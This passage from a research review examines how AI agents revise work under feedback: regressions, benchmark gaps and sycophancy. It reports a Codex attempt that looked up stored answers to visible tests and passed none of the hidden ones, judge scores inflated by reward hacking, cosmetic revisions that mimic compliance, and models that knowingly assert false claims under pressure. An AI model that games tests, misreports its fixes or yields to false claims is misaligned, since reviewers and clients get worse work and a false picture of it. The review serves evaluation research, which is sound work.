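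On the programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's resubmissions were identical to its previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. In one case, the feedback included the function name that the tests required. Qwen noted the mismatch in its fourth attempt but kept the old name, while Sonnet renamed its function on the second attempt and passed.

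Other revisions were cosmetic. In one task, GPT-5.2 was supposed to advise on side jobs and decline any other topic. The user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the model answered. After feedback that it should have declined, it kept the answer and changed only the job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. All five attempts failed. A hurried human reviewer might have noticed the new text and assumed that the model had dealt with the complaint.

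Revisions that satisfied every request often still failed because they broke a criterion that had passed before, which is called a regression. Regressions were common on the DKR and instruction-following tasks, where an answer must meet many criteria at once, and less common in programming. In one DKR task, GPT-5.2 had to review material for a podcast under 18 requirements. Over the first four attempts, the number of failed requirements fell from four to three, two and then one. In the fifth, the model fixed the last failure, which concerned generalisations about groups of people. But it did so by suggesting new wording where the rubric required it to leave serious problems for someone else to handle, so it failed a requirement it had met in the previous two attempts.

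This explains why regressions look rare in the experiment on critics, where only about 2% of the criteria that had passed at first were failing in the best later attempt. A client who gets the latest version isn't protected from regressions in this way unless someone compares it with the earlier ones.

When Yen and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14 points on the medical questions and by 6 on the DKR tasks, but hardly changed in programming. They did not establish why, but a summary may well omit details that the agent needs to keep what was already right.

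### Regressions in long reports

Regressions are a bigger problem for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on research questions with rubrics written by experts. A simulated reviewer asked each agent either to cover one missing point or to change the format. The agents carried out more than 90% of the requests for content. But on average, 31% of the criteria that the earlier draft had covered at least partly scored lower after a request for content, and 21% scored lower after a request about format.

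A reviewer who checks only the requested change would therefore be satisfied nine times out of ten. Yet after a request for one missing point, four of the five agents covered less of the rubric than before, on all three sets of questions. For OpenAI's agent, the share of cited claims that the sources supported also fell by 10 to 17 points. When asked only to reflect on its report and revise it, Perplexity's agent returned a version with no citations 68% of the time.

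Further rounds did not reliably solve the problem, because agents also undid their own corrections. By the fourth version, Perplexity's agent met 66% of all the requests it had received so far, compared with 90% after the first request. Three of the five agents improved gradually over the rounds, but all five did much worse than they would have if they had kept everything that was already right.

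In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) got better results from broader comments. Their simulated reviewer looked at the whole pattern of met and unmet criteria and advised the agent on two or three themes, such as topics to investigate more deeply or kinds of source to consult. The table shows the changes in three models' scores, in points out of 100. Self-reflection and the first round of feedback start from the first draft, while the second round starts from the draft revised in the first round. The last two columns also refer to the second round.

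| Model | Self-reflection | First round of feedback | Second round of feedback | Met criteria lost | Five-word sequences kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +2.4 | +15.4 | +1.3 | 18.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.1 | +11.4 | −5.0 | 23.6% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.5 | +8.2 | +4.0 | 9.0% | 26.7% |

All three agents' software rewrites the whole report in each round. GPT-4.1 kept almost none of its earlier wording and had to satisfy every criterion again, whereas DeepSeek built on its previous text and lost much less. With only three models, the link between rewriting and regressions is suggestive at best. Losses were about as large after self-reflection as after the first round of feedback, which suggests that rewriting causes much of the loss whatever the reviewer asks for. However, Chen and colleagues found more regressions after specific requests than after self-reflection.

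The theory's formula for repeated revision explains why the second round helped DeepSeek and hurt GPT-4.1. In that round, GPT-4.1 repaired 27% of its unmet criteria and lost 24% of those it had met. If both rates stayed constant, its share of met criteria would approach 0.27 / (0.24 + 0.27), or about 54%. GPT-4.1 started the round above that level, at 62%, so its share fell. DeepSeek's rates imply a level of about 78%, and its share rose from 71% to 75%. An agent that loses a quarter of its met criteria in each round therefore needs a very high repair rate to benefit from further rounds.

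The two studies seem to conflict on whether a single round of feedback helps. Both tested the same open-source agent software, running mainly on GPT-4.1-mini. Its coverage fell by 5 to 12 points in Chen and colleagues' experiment, while its overall score rose by 15 in the other. The studies used different benchmarks and judges, but the breadth of the feedback could plausibly explain the difference. When Chen and colleagues put more missing points into one request, coverage rose and regressions became less frequent. For such agents, one long list of comments may work better than the same comments spread over several rounds.

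Broad advice cannot help if the agent cannot act on it. In one of Sabharwal and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4.1 had to analyse the cash flow of the exchange operator CME Group, and the reviewer told it to use quarterly filings. The agent found one of the figures but declared another unavailable, so the calculations that depended on it failed. In the rewrite, it also replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and left out a $500 million debt it had previously listed. The score fell from 14 to 10.

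Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a separate model with a search tool edits the report, instead of the original agent rewriting it. For OpenAI's agent, this cut the share of covered criteria that got worse from 30% to 11%, and coverage rose by 5 points instead of falling by 4. But the share of cited claims that the sources supported fell by 30 points, compared with 22 without the remedy. A client would probably notice the better coverage sooner than the worse citations.

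### What a reviewer with the answer key leaves out

In most of these experiments, the reviewer had the grading criteria or the expected answers. The critic that repaired 73.8% of the failed criteria used the same rubric as the grader, and the checklist feedback in RefineBench named the items that decided the result. The programming feedback revealed expected outputs from tests that the next attempt had to pass. Large gains under these conditions are evidence that agents can carry out correct and relevant instructions, but they don't show whether an ordinary client would give such instructions.

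The answer key also removes the approval gap. In Yen and colleagues' tests, the reviewer accepts an attempt exactly when it passes the benchmark's check, so the false acceptance rate is zero by design. A higher Seq@K therefore cannot show whether the agent has become better at getting wrong work approved.

Simulated reviewers also differ from people in ways that matter over several rounds. They do not get tired by the fifth version, misremember which product drove sales, or give in because the agent sounded confident and friendly. Chen and colleagues asked people to check their simulated comments and found that the comments were natural and easy to act on. But they point out that real comments can be ambiguous or even contradictory, and they expect such comments to cause agents even more trouble. Researchers can test the effects of some of these differences with feedback from paid experts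 and with deliberately wrong feedback.

A model that judges without an answer key has its own weaknesses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) cites earlier evidence that model judges favour longer and more agreeable answers. Such a judge may overrate the same polished but wrong work that a person would, or it may make different mistakes. To find out whether an agent is exploiting these weaknesses, researchers need a second check that does not influence the revisions.

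### When the score rises and the work does not

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, added human scoring to a loop for editing 23 college application essays by real applicants. The same model acted as judge, scoring each essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and as author, rewriting it. The loop ran for five rounds. People with a background in the humanities scored every version by the same rubric, and each person saw only one version of any given essay.

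With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure. It happened without any training, because the text of earlier rounds influenced the later ones.

The same model gave scores close to the human ones when it judged each essay without the preceding dialogue. The gap also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Shared context therefore seems to have been a major cause, and using a new judge without the earlier context for each version is a simple precaution. The effect was weaker in GPT-4, and human scores for its essays were rising again by the end. Both models are several generations old, so the size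 of the gap is weak evidence about current agents.

Newer studies have found similar gaps when automatic tests replace the reviewer. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run a set of visible tests and revise their programs until these passed. Each visible test covered one feature, while hidden tests combined features as real users would. The written specification already required everything in the hidden tests. The visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate is similar to the approval gap.

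Every model passed nearly all of the visible tests, but the gap for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised the revisions. Further revisions did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it widened. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none reached zero.

The most extreme case was a task to write a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run. In an early attempt, the agent Codex wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later attempt only looked up stored answers to the visible tests, and passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the later attempt because its visible score was higher, so a client who saw only the test results would have received the worse program.

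Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they found deliberate tricks like this to be rare. More often, features worked alone but failed in combination. One database program passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts did not share information. The gap measures how much the visible result overstates the quality of the work, which matters more to the client than how often agents game the tests. It can't measure how often they do, because an incomplete program written in good faith would produce the same gap. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

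Model judges can cause similar problems when a system uses their scores to improve itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes edits that broke no rules and changed nothing of substance, yet raised the score because they suited the judge's phrasing. The judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 52% of the full set of 54. Using a judge from a different developer may not solve the problem, since *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports that the errors it studied carry over between model families.

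Rising scores from such a judge are therefore hard to interpret unless someone has checked the work separately. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that chooses questions for an economic dataset, runs the statistics and writes a paper. A person selects the question and decides at the end whether the paper is good enough, but an AI reviewer directs the revisions in between. Over 12 completed runs, the reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. Clarity gained 2.1 points and the credibility of the causal reasoning 1.4. Novelty gained only 0.3, which is unsurprising because the research question was fixed before the first draft.

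Some of this improvement is probably real. In 10 of the 12 runs, the reviewer asked for additional robustness checks, and the system can run new analyses in response. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and reviewed the papers, which Zhu and Wang acknowledge makes the evaluation potentially circular. The reviewer may have rewarded the papers for mentioning the checks it had asked for, whether or not the results justified more confidence. Economists could test this by scoring first and final drafts without knowing which was which.

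## Experiments with human reviewers

Human reviewers usually lack the answer key that most of the simulated reviewers had, but they may know things about the job that nobody has written down. To measure the effect of their comments, an experiment has to compare the agent's revisions with retries made without feedback, and have someone other than the reviewer check the results. Experiments with human reviewers rarely do both.

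### One round of feedback on freelance jobs

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI agents on 322 jobs that clients of the online marketplace Upwork had paid freelancers to do. The jobs ranged from translation and data entry to engineering and software. Upwork chose only simple, clearly defined jobs to give the agents a reasonable chance, according to its *Human+Agent Productivity Index*, the company's public presentation of the results. Nine out of ten jobs had budgets between $10 and $200. Jobs this simple make up less than 6% of the value of work on the platform, according to Upwork (2025).

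For each job, an experienced freelancer wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria. The agent produced a first version from the job description and the rubric. A freelancer then graded each criterion and explained what was wrong. A job counted as complete only if the work met every criterion labelled critical or important. If it didn't, the agent could read the comments and try again. VentureBeat reports that the freelancers spent about 20 minutes on each round of feedback.

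| Agent | Complete at first attempt | Complete after feedback | Gain in points | Relative gain | Retried failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 | 28.9% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 | 62.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 | 71.4% | 19.0% |

Upwork advertises that working with people raised completion rates "by up to 70%", which is GPT-5's relative gain. The agent completed 63 of 322 jobs at the first attempt and another 45 after feedback, an increase of 71% in completed jobs but of 14 percentage points in the completion rate. Even with feedback, GPT-5 failed two thirds of the jobs. Relative gains also rank the agents misleadingly. Claude Sonnet 4 has the smallest relative gain because it completed twice as many jobs at the first attempt, although after feedback it completed the largest share of the jobs it had first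 failed.

### How much of the gain came from the feedback

Yi and colleagues did not let the agents retry the same failed jobs without feedback. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot separate the benefit of the comments from the benefit of a second attempt.

Much of the gain could come from the second attempt itself rather than the reviewers' comments. GPT-5 completed 19.6% of all jobs at the first attempt, and 19.0% of the failed jobs that it retried with comments. If every job had been equally hard, retries without comments would have done just as well. Failed jobs are probably harder than average, so retries without comments would have completed fewer than 19% of them, but the experiment does not show how many fewer. With simulated reviewers, retries without comments fixed more than a third of failed criteria.

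The number of completed jobs also could not fall, because the agents never reopened a job that had passed. Grading errors could therefore only raise the total in the second round. If a freelancer wrongly failed a good first version and then passed an equally good second one, the job would count as rescued, while a job passed by mistake would stay complete. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often two freelancers would have given the same grade.

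The average rubric score, which is the share of criteria that a job passes, is somewhat better evidence. When an agent retried a job, the new score replaced the old one even if it was lower, so the average could have fallen, but it rose by 6 to 9 points out of 100. However, the agents retried only jobs that had gone badly, and some of those would have gone better the next time anyway.

The freelancers who gave the feedback also graded the revised work, using the same rubric for both, and may have been inclined to accept a version that followed their advice. Even so, the gains are far smaller than GPT-5's gain from guided refinement in RefineBench, where the agent had more rounds and was told about criteria it had not seen before. Some of the freelance jobs may also have been impossible for the agents, even with feedback. One of Upwork's sample jobs asks for a spreadsheet of every bank listed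 on a certain website, and the agents had no web access.

Whether the feedback is worth paying for depends on its separate effect. Yi and colleagues give a formula for the job value at which a more expensive method breaks even:

break-even value = extra cost / extra chance of success

Suppose review adds $10 to the average cost of a job. With GPT-5's 14-point gain, review pays off for jobs worth more than 10 / 0.14, or about $71. If unaided retries would have produced half of that gain at almost no cost, the break-even value rises to about $143. For many jobs worth between $71 and $143, the decision to hire a reviewer would depend on the missing comparison with unaided retries.

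### What the rubrics left out

Yi and colleagues caution that work may pass a rubric without satisfying the client. They told the freelancers to write objective criteria that anyone could check within a minute or two and to avoid words such as "professional". Upwork adds that the index does not measure tone or style, so a completed project may fall short of what a human professional would deliver.

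In one sample job, a company that compares airport parking prices wanted a web page translated into fluent, native Italian. The rubric's requirements include an Italian translation, the same links as the original, a PDF file and a length of 1,675 words, but none of them covers the quality of the Italian. An agent could therefore complete the job with a clumsy translation that the client would have rejected.

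Other criteria require more than the client did. One client requested a medical blog post and promised to supply the topic later, but the rubric requires the title "3 Causes of Obesity That Go Beyond How Much You Eat" and several mentions of a particular doctor. The rubric seems to describe one finished article. Feedback that led an agent towards that article would raise the completion rate without making the post more useful to the client.

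Upwork also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it earns money when clients hire freelancers. It presents the results as support for its belief that people and AI work best together. Its researchers state the main weaknesses of the design, but the company advertises the figure without mentioning them.

### Guiding the agent and choosing between versions

A reviewer can help by telling the agent what to change or by choosing which version to keep. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested these two roles separately, with other people judging the results. The experiments involved 737 people.

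The task was to recreate a picture of an animal by writing code that draws it. An instructor looked at the target picture and the latest drawing, and told GPT-5 in ordinary language how to improve the code. In the next round, a selector compared the new drawing with the previous one and kept whichever looked more like the target. This went on for 15 rounds. Separate raters then scored how closely each drawing resembled the target.

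In the first round, drawings made with human and AI instructors got similar scores. Over the 15 rounds, the drawings improved by 23% when people filled both roles but got worse when GPT-5 filled both. The table shows the average scores for the last three rounds; two of these averages are calculated from the differences that Hu and colleagues report.

| Instructor | A person selects | GPT-5 selects | New version always kept |
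|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 2.70 | 2.88 | 2.26 |
| GPT-5 | 2.27 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

Even without selection, people's instructions led to better drawings than GPT-5's, so the comments themselves made a difference. In the worked example of fresh attempts, by contrast, the whole gain came from the reviewer's choice of version. When people gave the instructions, choosing between versions added another 0.44 points. GPT-5 chose about as well as people did, and the difference between 2.88 and 2.70 could be due to chance.

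The selectors' acceptance rates were a poor guide to final quality. When people gave the instructions, human selectors accepted 66% of the new versions and GPT-5 accepted 38%, yet the final drawings were about equally good.

A model would also have been a poor judge of the whole experiment. GPT-5 rated the drawings about two points higher than people did, and its ratings were practically the same for human-led and AI-led drawings.

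Human instructions averaged 18 words and mostly named what needed changing. GPT-5's averaged 755 words and described the animal in detail, down to texture and lighting. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words did not help, so length was not the main problem. When GPT-5 replaced human reviewers in a quarter of the rounds, the final score fell from 2.70 to 2.23, and the drawings no longer improved from round to round.

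The experiment compares human comments with a model's comments but does not test retries without comments. Part of the human lead therefore exists because GPT-5's instructions made drawings worse, although the human-led drawings also improved. The gap may have narrowed since, as the final score with Claude Opus 4.5 as instructor and selector was 2.25, well above GPT-5's, and current models are several releases newer.

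The task also suits human reviewers unusually well. They see the target and the result side by side, so the work can't contain a hidden fault like the duplicate invoice in the finance manager's spreadsheet.

### What users write and what they do

Many faults in a website appear only when someone tries to use it. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes RELIEF, a method that uses such experiences first to repair websites and then to train the models that built them. Inkling Small and Qwen 3.8 27B generated the 200 websites, which imitated real ones.

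The researchers asked 24 people to carry out tasks on these websites while a browser extension recorded their screens. The participants then watched their recordings and wrote 341 comments. A Gemini model also checked the recordings for bugs and signs of confusion, and listed 585 problems. For comparison, one AI agent tried out the websites itself and another only read their code.

The same coding agent then revised the websites separately for each of the four kinds of feedback. To check the results, Li and colleagues had another agent, which had no part in writing the feedback, attempt 100 tasks on the original and revised versions. The check therefore did not depend on whether the users liked the new version.

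In the second stage, the researchers edited the records of how the models had built the websites so that each model appeared to have written the revised version from the start. They trained the models on these records and then had them build 14 new websites, on which an agent attempted 184 tasks. The table shows how the percentage of tasks completed changed, compared with the original websites in the first stage and with the models before this training in the second.

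| Source of the feedback | Revised websites: Inkling | Revised websites: Qwen | After training: Inkling | After training: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' written comments | +2 | −1 | −3.3 | +2.7 |
| Recordings of use | +4 | 0 | +6.0 | +7.1 |
| An agent using the website | +5 | +1 | +3.8 | +6.0 |
| Code inspection | +5 | +3 | −7.1 | −0.5 |

In the first stage, one percentage point is a single task, so the users' written comments had no detectable effect. Code inspection, which needed no people, did at least as well as every other source of feedback. But it also supplied about 15 criticisms per website, several times more than any other source, which may explain its advantage. Qwen's websites had little room for improvement because the agent could already complete 94% of the tasks. No website was revised without feedback, so even the gains of 5 points may come from a second pass by a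 different model rather than from the feedback.

The users' comments may also have led to fixes for problems that the check could not detect. A quarter of the comments were about filters and sorting, and a fifth were about the shopping cart and checkout. An agent may get through a confusing filter menu that would annoy a person. Li and colleagues note that task completion cannot distinguish between two websites that both allow the task but differ in ease of use.

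The models trained on recordings completed the most tasks, and people also liked their websites best. Six annotators tried out pairs of websites without knowing which model had built them, and chose the one that better supported the task. Li and colleagues converted 400 of these comparisons into Elo scores, a rating system used in chess. The models trained on recordings scored 1023 (Inkling) and 1014 (Qwen), compared with 997 and 1007 for the untrained models. The models trained on code inspection scored lowest, at 974 and 982, even though revisions based on code inspection had done best in the first stage. Feedback that works well for revising a finished website may therefore be poor training data for a model that builds websites.

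These differences are small and uncertain. The largest gap, 49 points, means winning about 57% of comparisons, and the confidence intervals overlap. The completion rates come from only 14 websites with about 13 tasks each, so a single website failing to load could lower a model's score by as much as the gap between the models trained on recordings and the untrained ones. The results suggest that a model could learn more from watching people use a product than from reading their written comments, but a larger study might well find the opposite.

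### Faults that a model misses by itself

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* argues that users find faults that models miss, so human feedback may add something that another pass by a model would not. Besides testing real users' comments, the researchers planted 2,000 errors in good answers to technical questions. In one example, they shortened a database command so that it deleted all users instead of only the inactive ones.

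A model with access to the planted error wrote feedback at three levels of detail. Two other models then tried to correct the answers. The table gives the percentage of errors they repaired.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| There is an error | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the error is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Even telling a model only that something was wrong helped a little, and giving more detail helped more. The weaker model benefited most. Because the feedback was simulated, this part of the study measures how much accurate information helps, but not how often people supply it.

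The claim that models cannot detect the signal comes from a further test. The researchers showed a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two revisions of the same answer, one made with feedback and one without, and asked which was better. They looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the error and the other had not, so a good judge should always prefer the corrected answer. For planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 55% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had made the revisions, and in 81% when Qwen3-8B had. For real users' comments, the figures were 34% and 54%.

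The researchers suggest that a model tends to overlook the same errors when judging as when revising, and that changes in style sway its judgments. The evidence is fairly strong for planted errors, where human annotators largely agreed with the automatic labels of which errors a revision had fixed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For the real comments, kappa was only 0.24. Many of the revisions labelled as fixing a problem may not have fixed it, so the judge may have been right more often than 34% of the time.

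"Cannot detect" is also too strong in general, since Gemini 3 Flash repaired most errors of both kinds without help. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that a model can miss some errors both when it revises and when it judges, and that feedback can correct them. An experiment that uses a model as its only judge may therefore underestimate how much the feedback improved the work. Hu and colleagues' GPT-5 rater made a similar mistake with the drawings.

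The study probably leaves out some of the most valuable human comments. The researchers wanted feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, so they used a filter that kept only 48% of the real comments. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan, the filter removes that comment. But an agent can't work out such a fact from the request, and a client would want the agent to act on it.

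### Why people give poor feedback

Reviewers who have useful information often don't pass it on. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback, some of it as brief as "wrong". To find out why, they interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chat systems for complex tasks such as research and programming. They identified four barriers:

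- Common ground: the system loses sight of the goal, and the user restarts the chat or does the work alone, which throws away the shared context.
- Verifiability: the user cannot easily tell whether an answer is true or whether the system has made a correction properly, and so skips the check.
- Communication: the system does not ask what an unclear comment means, and the user struggles to explain the fault.
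- Informativeness: the system does too little or changes things nobody asked it to change, and the user answers with something like "try again".

The barriers reinforce one another. A vague comment leads to a poor revision, which makes the next comment seem less worthwhile. One participant stopped giving feedback once a system got basic things wrong more than twice. Another described checking only the overall structure of an answer as "more of a gut check".

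Some participants accepted an answer they knew was inadequate because it was quicker to fix it themselves. In a log of approvals, this would look like a success. The approval rate can therefore exceed the rate of goal achievement even when reviewers notice the faults. The worked examples of repeated review did not account for this.

Sharma and colleagues then built an interface to lower the barriers. Users could attach comments to particular passages, compare two versions side by side, and open a panel in which the model helped them turn a vague reaction into a clear instruction. Twenty people each did one writing task with this interface and one with ordinary ChatGPT.

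The share of comments that referred to the goal of the task rose from 32% to 58%, and the share that specified what to change rose from 66% to 91%. The average comment grew from 242 characters to 585. The increase in clearly worded comments, from 78% to 85%, could be due to chance.

However, participants rated the finished texts almost the same, at 3.91 out of 5 with the new interface and 3.87 with ChatGPT. Nobody else judged the texts, so the trial can't show whether better comments produced better writing. With only 20 people, the trial could also have missed a modest change in satisfaction. The extra effort may have lowered the ratings, since nine participants felt that they still bore the burden of giving the right feedback.

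The interface did little to make the model's replies easier to verify, and in both conditions about half of them contained something the user could not readily check. Other displays may do better. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people reviewed an agent's finished tasks either as a chat or as a workflow whose steps they could inspect and rerun. In one task, the agent had mistaken a fictional place in a CV for a location in Europe. Reviewers judged more accurately with the workflow on every task, though by varying amounts.

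Reviewers who know the work well may find it easier to say what is wrong. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers at Microsoft use a coding agent on 33 open issues in software projects they had contributed to. Of the developers' requests for new code, 49% contained expert knowledge that the agent could not have found in the issue or the test results, compared with 65% of their requests for revisions. The developers seem to have noticed what the agent needed to know only after seeing what it got wrong.

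The developers were satisfied with the result for 16 of the 29 issues that they did not abandon for unrelated reasons. Those who gave the agent one step at a time succeeded more often than those who gave it the whole issue at once. But the developers chose their own strategies, so the difference may reflect the kind of issue or the developer's experience with the project.

Success in this study meant that the developer would have been willing to submit the code to the project, so it measured the developer's approval. After 23% of their messages, developers watched the agent work but checked neither the changed code nor the agent's explanation. Working in small steps may have led to better code, or it may have made developers more confident in code they had watched the agent write.

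## What agents do when the reviewer is wrong

An agent that follows a reviewer's mistaken comment can win approval but fail to achieve the goal. Suppose the finance manager misremembers and tells the agent to subtract a hotel refund that the hotel never paid. If the agent complies, the manager will probably approve the new total, even though it is wrong. If the agent keeps the original total and explains that the folder has no record of a refund, the total stays right, but the manager may reject it.

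Giving up a right answer because a reviewer wrongly objects is a form of sycophancy. In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model a question with a known answer. If the model answers correctly, a simulated user expresses doubt or suggests a different answer. The researchers then ask again and count how often the model abandons its correct answer. A careful experiment also includes a control in which the model retries without feedback.

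*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) linked sycophancy to the human preference data used in RLHF. The researchers described pairs of responses by 23 features and estimated how each one affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs. A reward model trained on these choices may therefore favour an agreeable wrong answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a weaker pattern in three such datasets. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

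*Are You Sure?* (2023) introduced the FlipFlop experiment, in which a user challenges a model's answers to classification tasks. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks when asked only "are you sure?" All of them changed wrong answers more often than right ones, yet their accuracy fell.

### When a challenge pays off

A model that is usually right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Suppose a model gets 70% of answers right, gives way to 20% of mistaken challenges and corrects 50% of its errors when challenged. If the reviewer challenges every answer, then

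points lost = 70 × 0.20 = 14

points gained = 30 × 0.50 = 15

and accuracy rises by a single point, to 71%. Everything else depends on how well the reviewer chooses what to challenge. The second reviewer in the table has the same error rates as the one in the worked examples of repeated review.

| Reviewer | Errors challenged | Right answers challenged | Points gained | Points lost | Final accuracy |
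|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges only errors | 100% | 0% | 15 | 0 | 85% |
| Usually spots errors | 70% | 10% | 10.5 | 1.4 | 79.1% |
| Challenges everything | 100% | 100% | 15 | 14 | 71% |
| Challenges half at random | 50% | 50% | 7.5 | 7 | 70.5% |
| Finds errors more convincing than right answers | 30% | 50% | 4.5 | 7 | 67.5% |

Better agents need more selective reviewers. If the model were right 90% of the time and the same two rates held, challenging every answer would lose 18 percentage points of accuracy and gain 5. To break even, the reviewer would have to be 3.6 times as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one.

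The example also assumes that agents correct half of the wrong answers that reviewers challenge. In a real experiment, agents replace some wrong answers with other wrong ones, so an agent that often changes its wrong answers does not necessarily correct them often.

### Rates in both directions

Two current models that often change their answers when challenged can differ in whether the challenge helps them. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked models to follow a small program through many steps and decide whether a number ended above a threshold. A user then expressed a fairly confident opinion that the answer was wrong. Compared with a control without the comment, this made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

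Sonnet showed numerical working in 15% of its replies when it was not challenged and in 70–91% under most of the politely worded challenges. The great majority of the recalculated answers were right. Haiku, by contrast, often changed its answer without showing a new calculation. In one case, it announced a recalculation, showed none and gave a new wrong value.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often four small open models changed right answers and how often they changed wrong ones. When the model was right, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When the model was wrong, the researchers gave it a passage of evidence, presented either as the user's own view or as a reference note. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, averaged across four datasets.

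| Model | Right to wrong, after a wrong suggestion | Wrong to right, after evidence from the user | Wrong to right, after a reference note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 53.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6 | 55.6 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9 | 44.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1 | 40.0 | 53.7 |

In three of the four models, users changed the model's answer more often with a wrong suggestion and no evidence than with good evidence. The comparison is not quite fair, because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder. But the same evidence was also less effective when presented as the user's view than as a reference note, which is a problem for reviewers who type what they know into the chat.

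*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested the same kind of message as a push toward wrong answers and toward right ones. Six simulated colleagues gave their answers without reasons. The rate of right-to-wrong changes was 15.6% when the group was divided and 62.9% when it was unanimously wrong. The rate of wrong-to-right changes was 32.7% when the group was divided and 51.5% when it was unanimously right. The models were again small, and they were also older.

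Other studies are more encouraging. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged models' answers to mathematics and medical questions. The models changed about 58% of their answers, according to *PARROT* (2025), and about 15% went from right to wrong, according to *SycoEval-EM* (2026), so most changes were corrections. Challenges that cited a source caused the most changes from right to wrong. In PARROT's own test, GPT-5 followed a false answer presented with authority only 4% of the time.

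Part of the disagreement comes from how the challenge is worded. Huang and Zhang found that on moral questions, GPT-5 mini's answers moved by 38 points after an opposing opinion and by 5 after a mild challenge that offered no alternative. Haiku's moved by 13 points after an opposing opinion and by 22 after a mild challenge. The effects were about 40 points larger on questions where the model's own answers were divided than on questions it always answered the same way. An agent is therefore most likely to give way on close calls, where the reviewer may also be unsure.

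### Several rounds of pressure

Testing a model with a single challenge may underestimate how often it would give in during a review loop, since a reviewer can repeat a mistaken request. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user who believes something false and never accepts the tested model's explanation. Each user message answered the tested model's last reply with a new argument. The conversation ended when the tested model asserted the false claim as its own view, or after 25 turns. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the tested model asserted the claim.

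| Model | False facts: 5 turns | False facts: 25 turns | Stereotypes: 5 turns | Stereotypes: 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The first turn is the original question, so five turns contain four challenges, as many as Apache Airflow's default settings allow. For each model, the figures for false facts include two to eight conversations in which the model did not first give the right answer. The five-turn columns are more relevant because few real reviewers would insist for 25 turns, and some would accept a good explanation.

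Models sometimes gave in to the user even though their reasoning still contained the right answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user on the twelfth turn. In its reasoning, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. Where Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning, it still contained the right position in 50–89% of the cases they analysed, depending on the model.

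### False complaints about finished work

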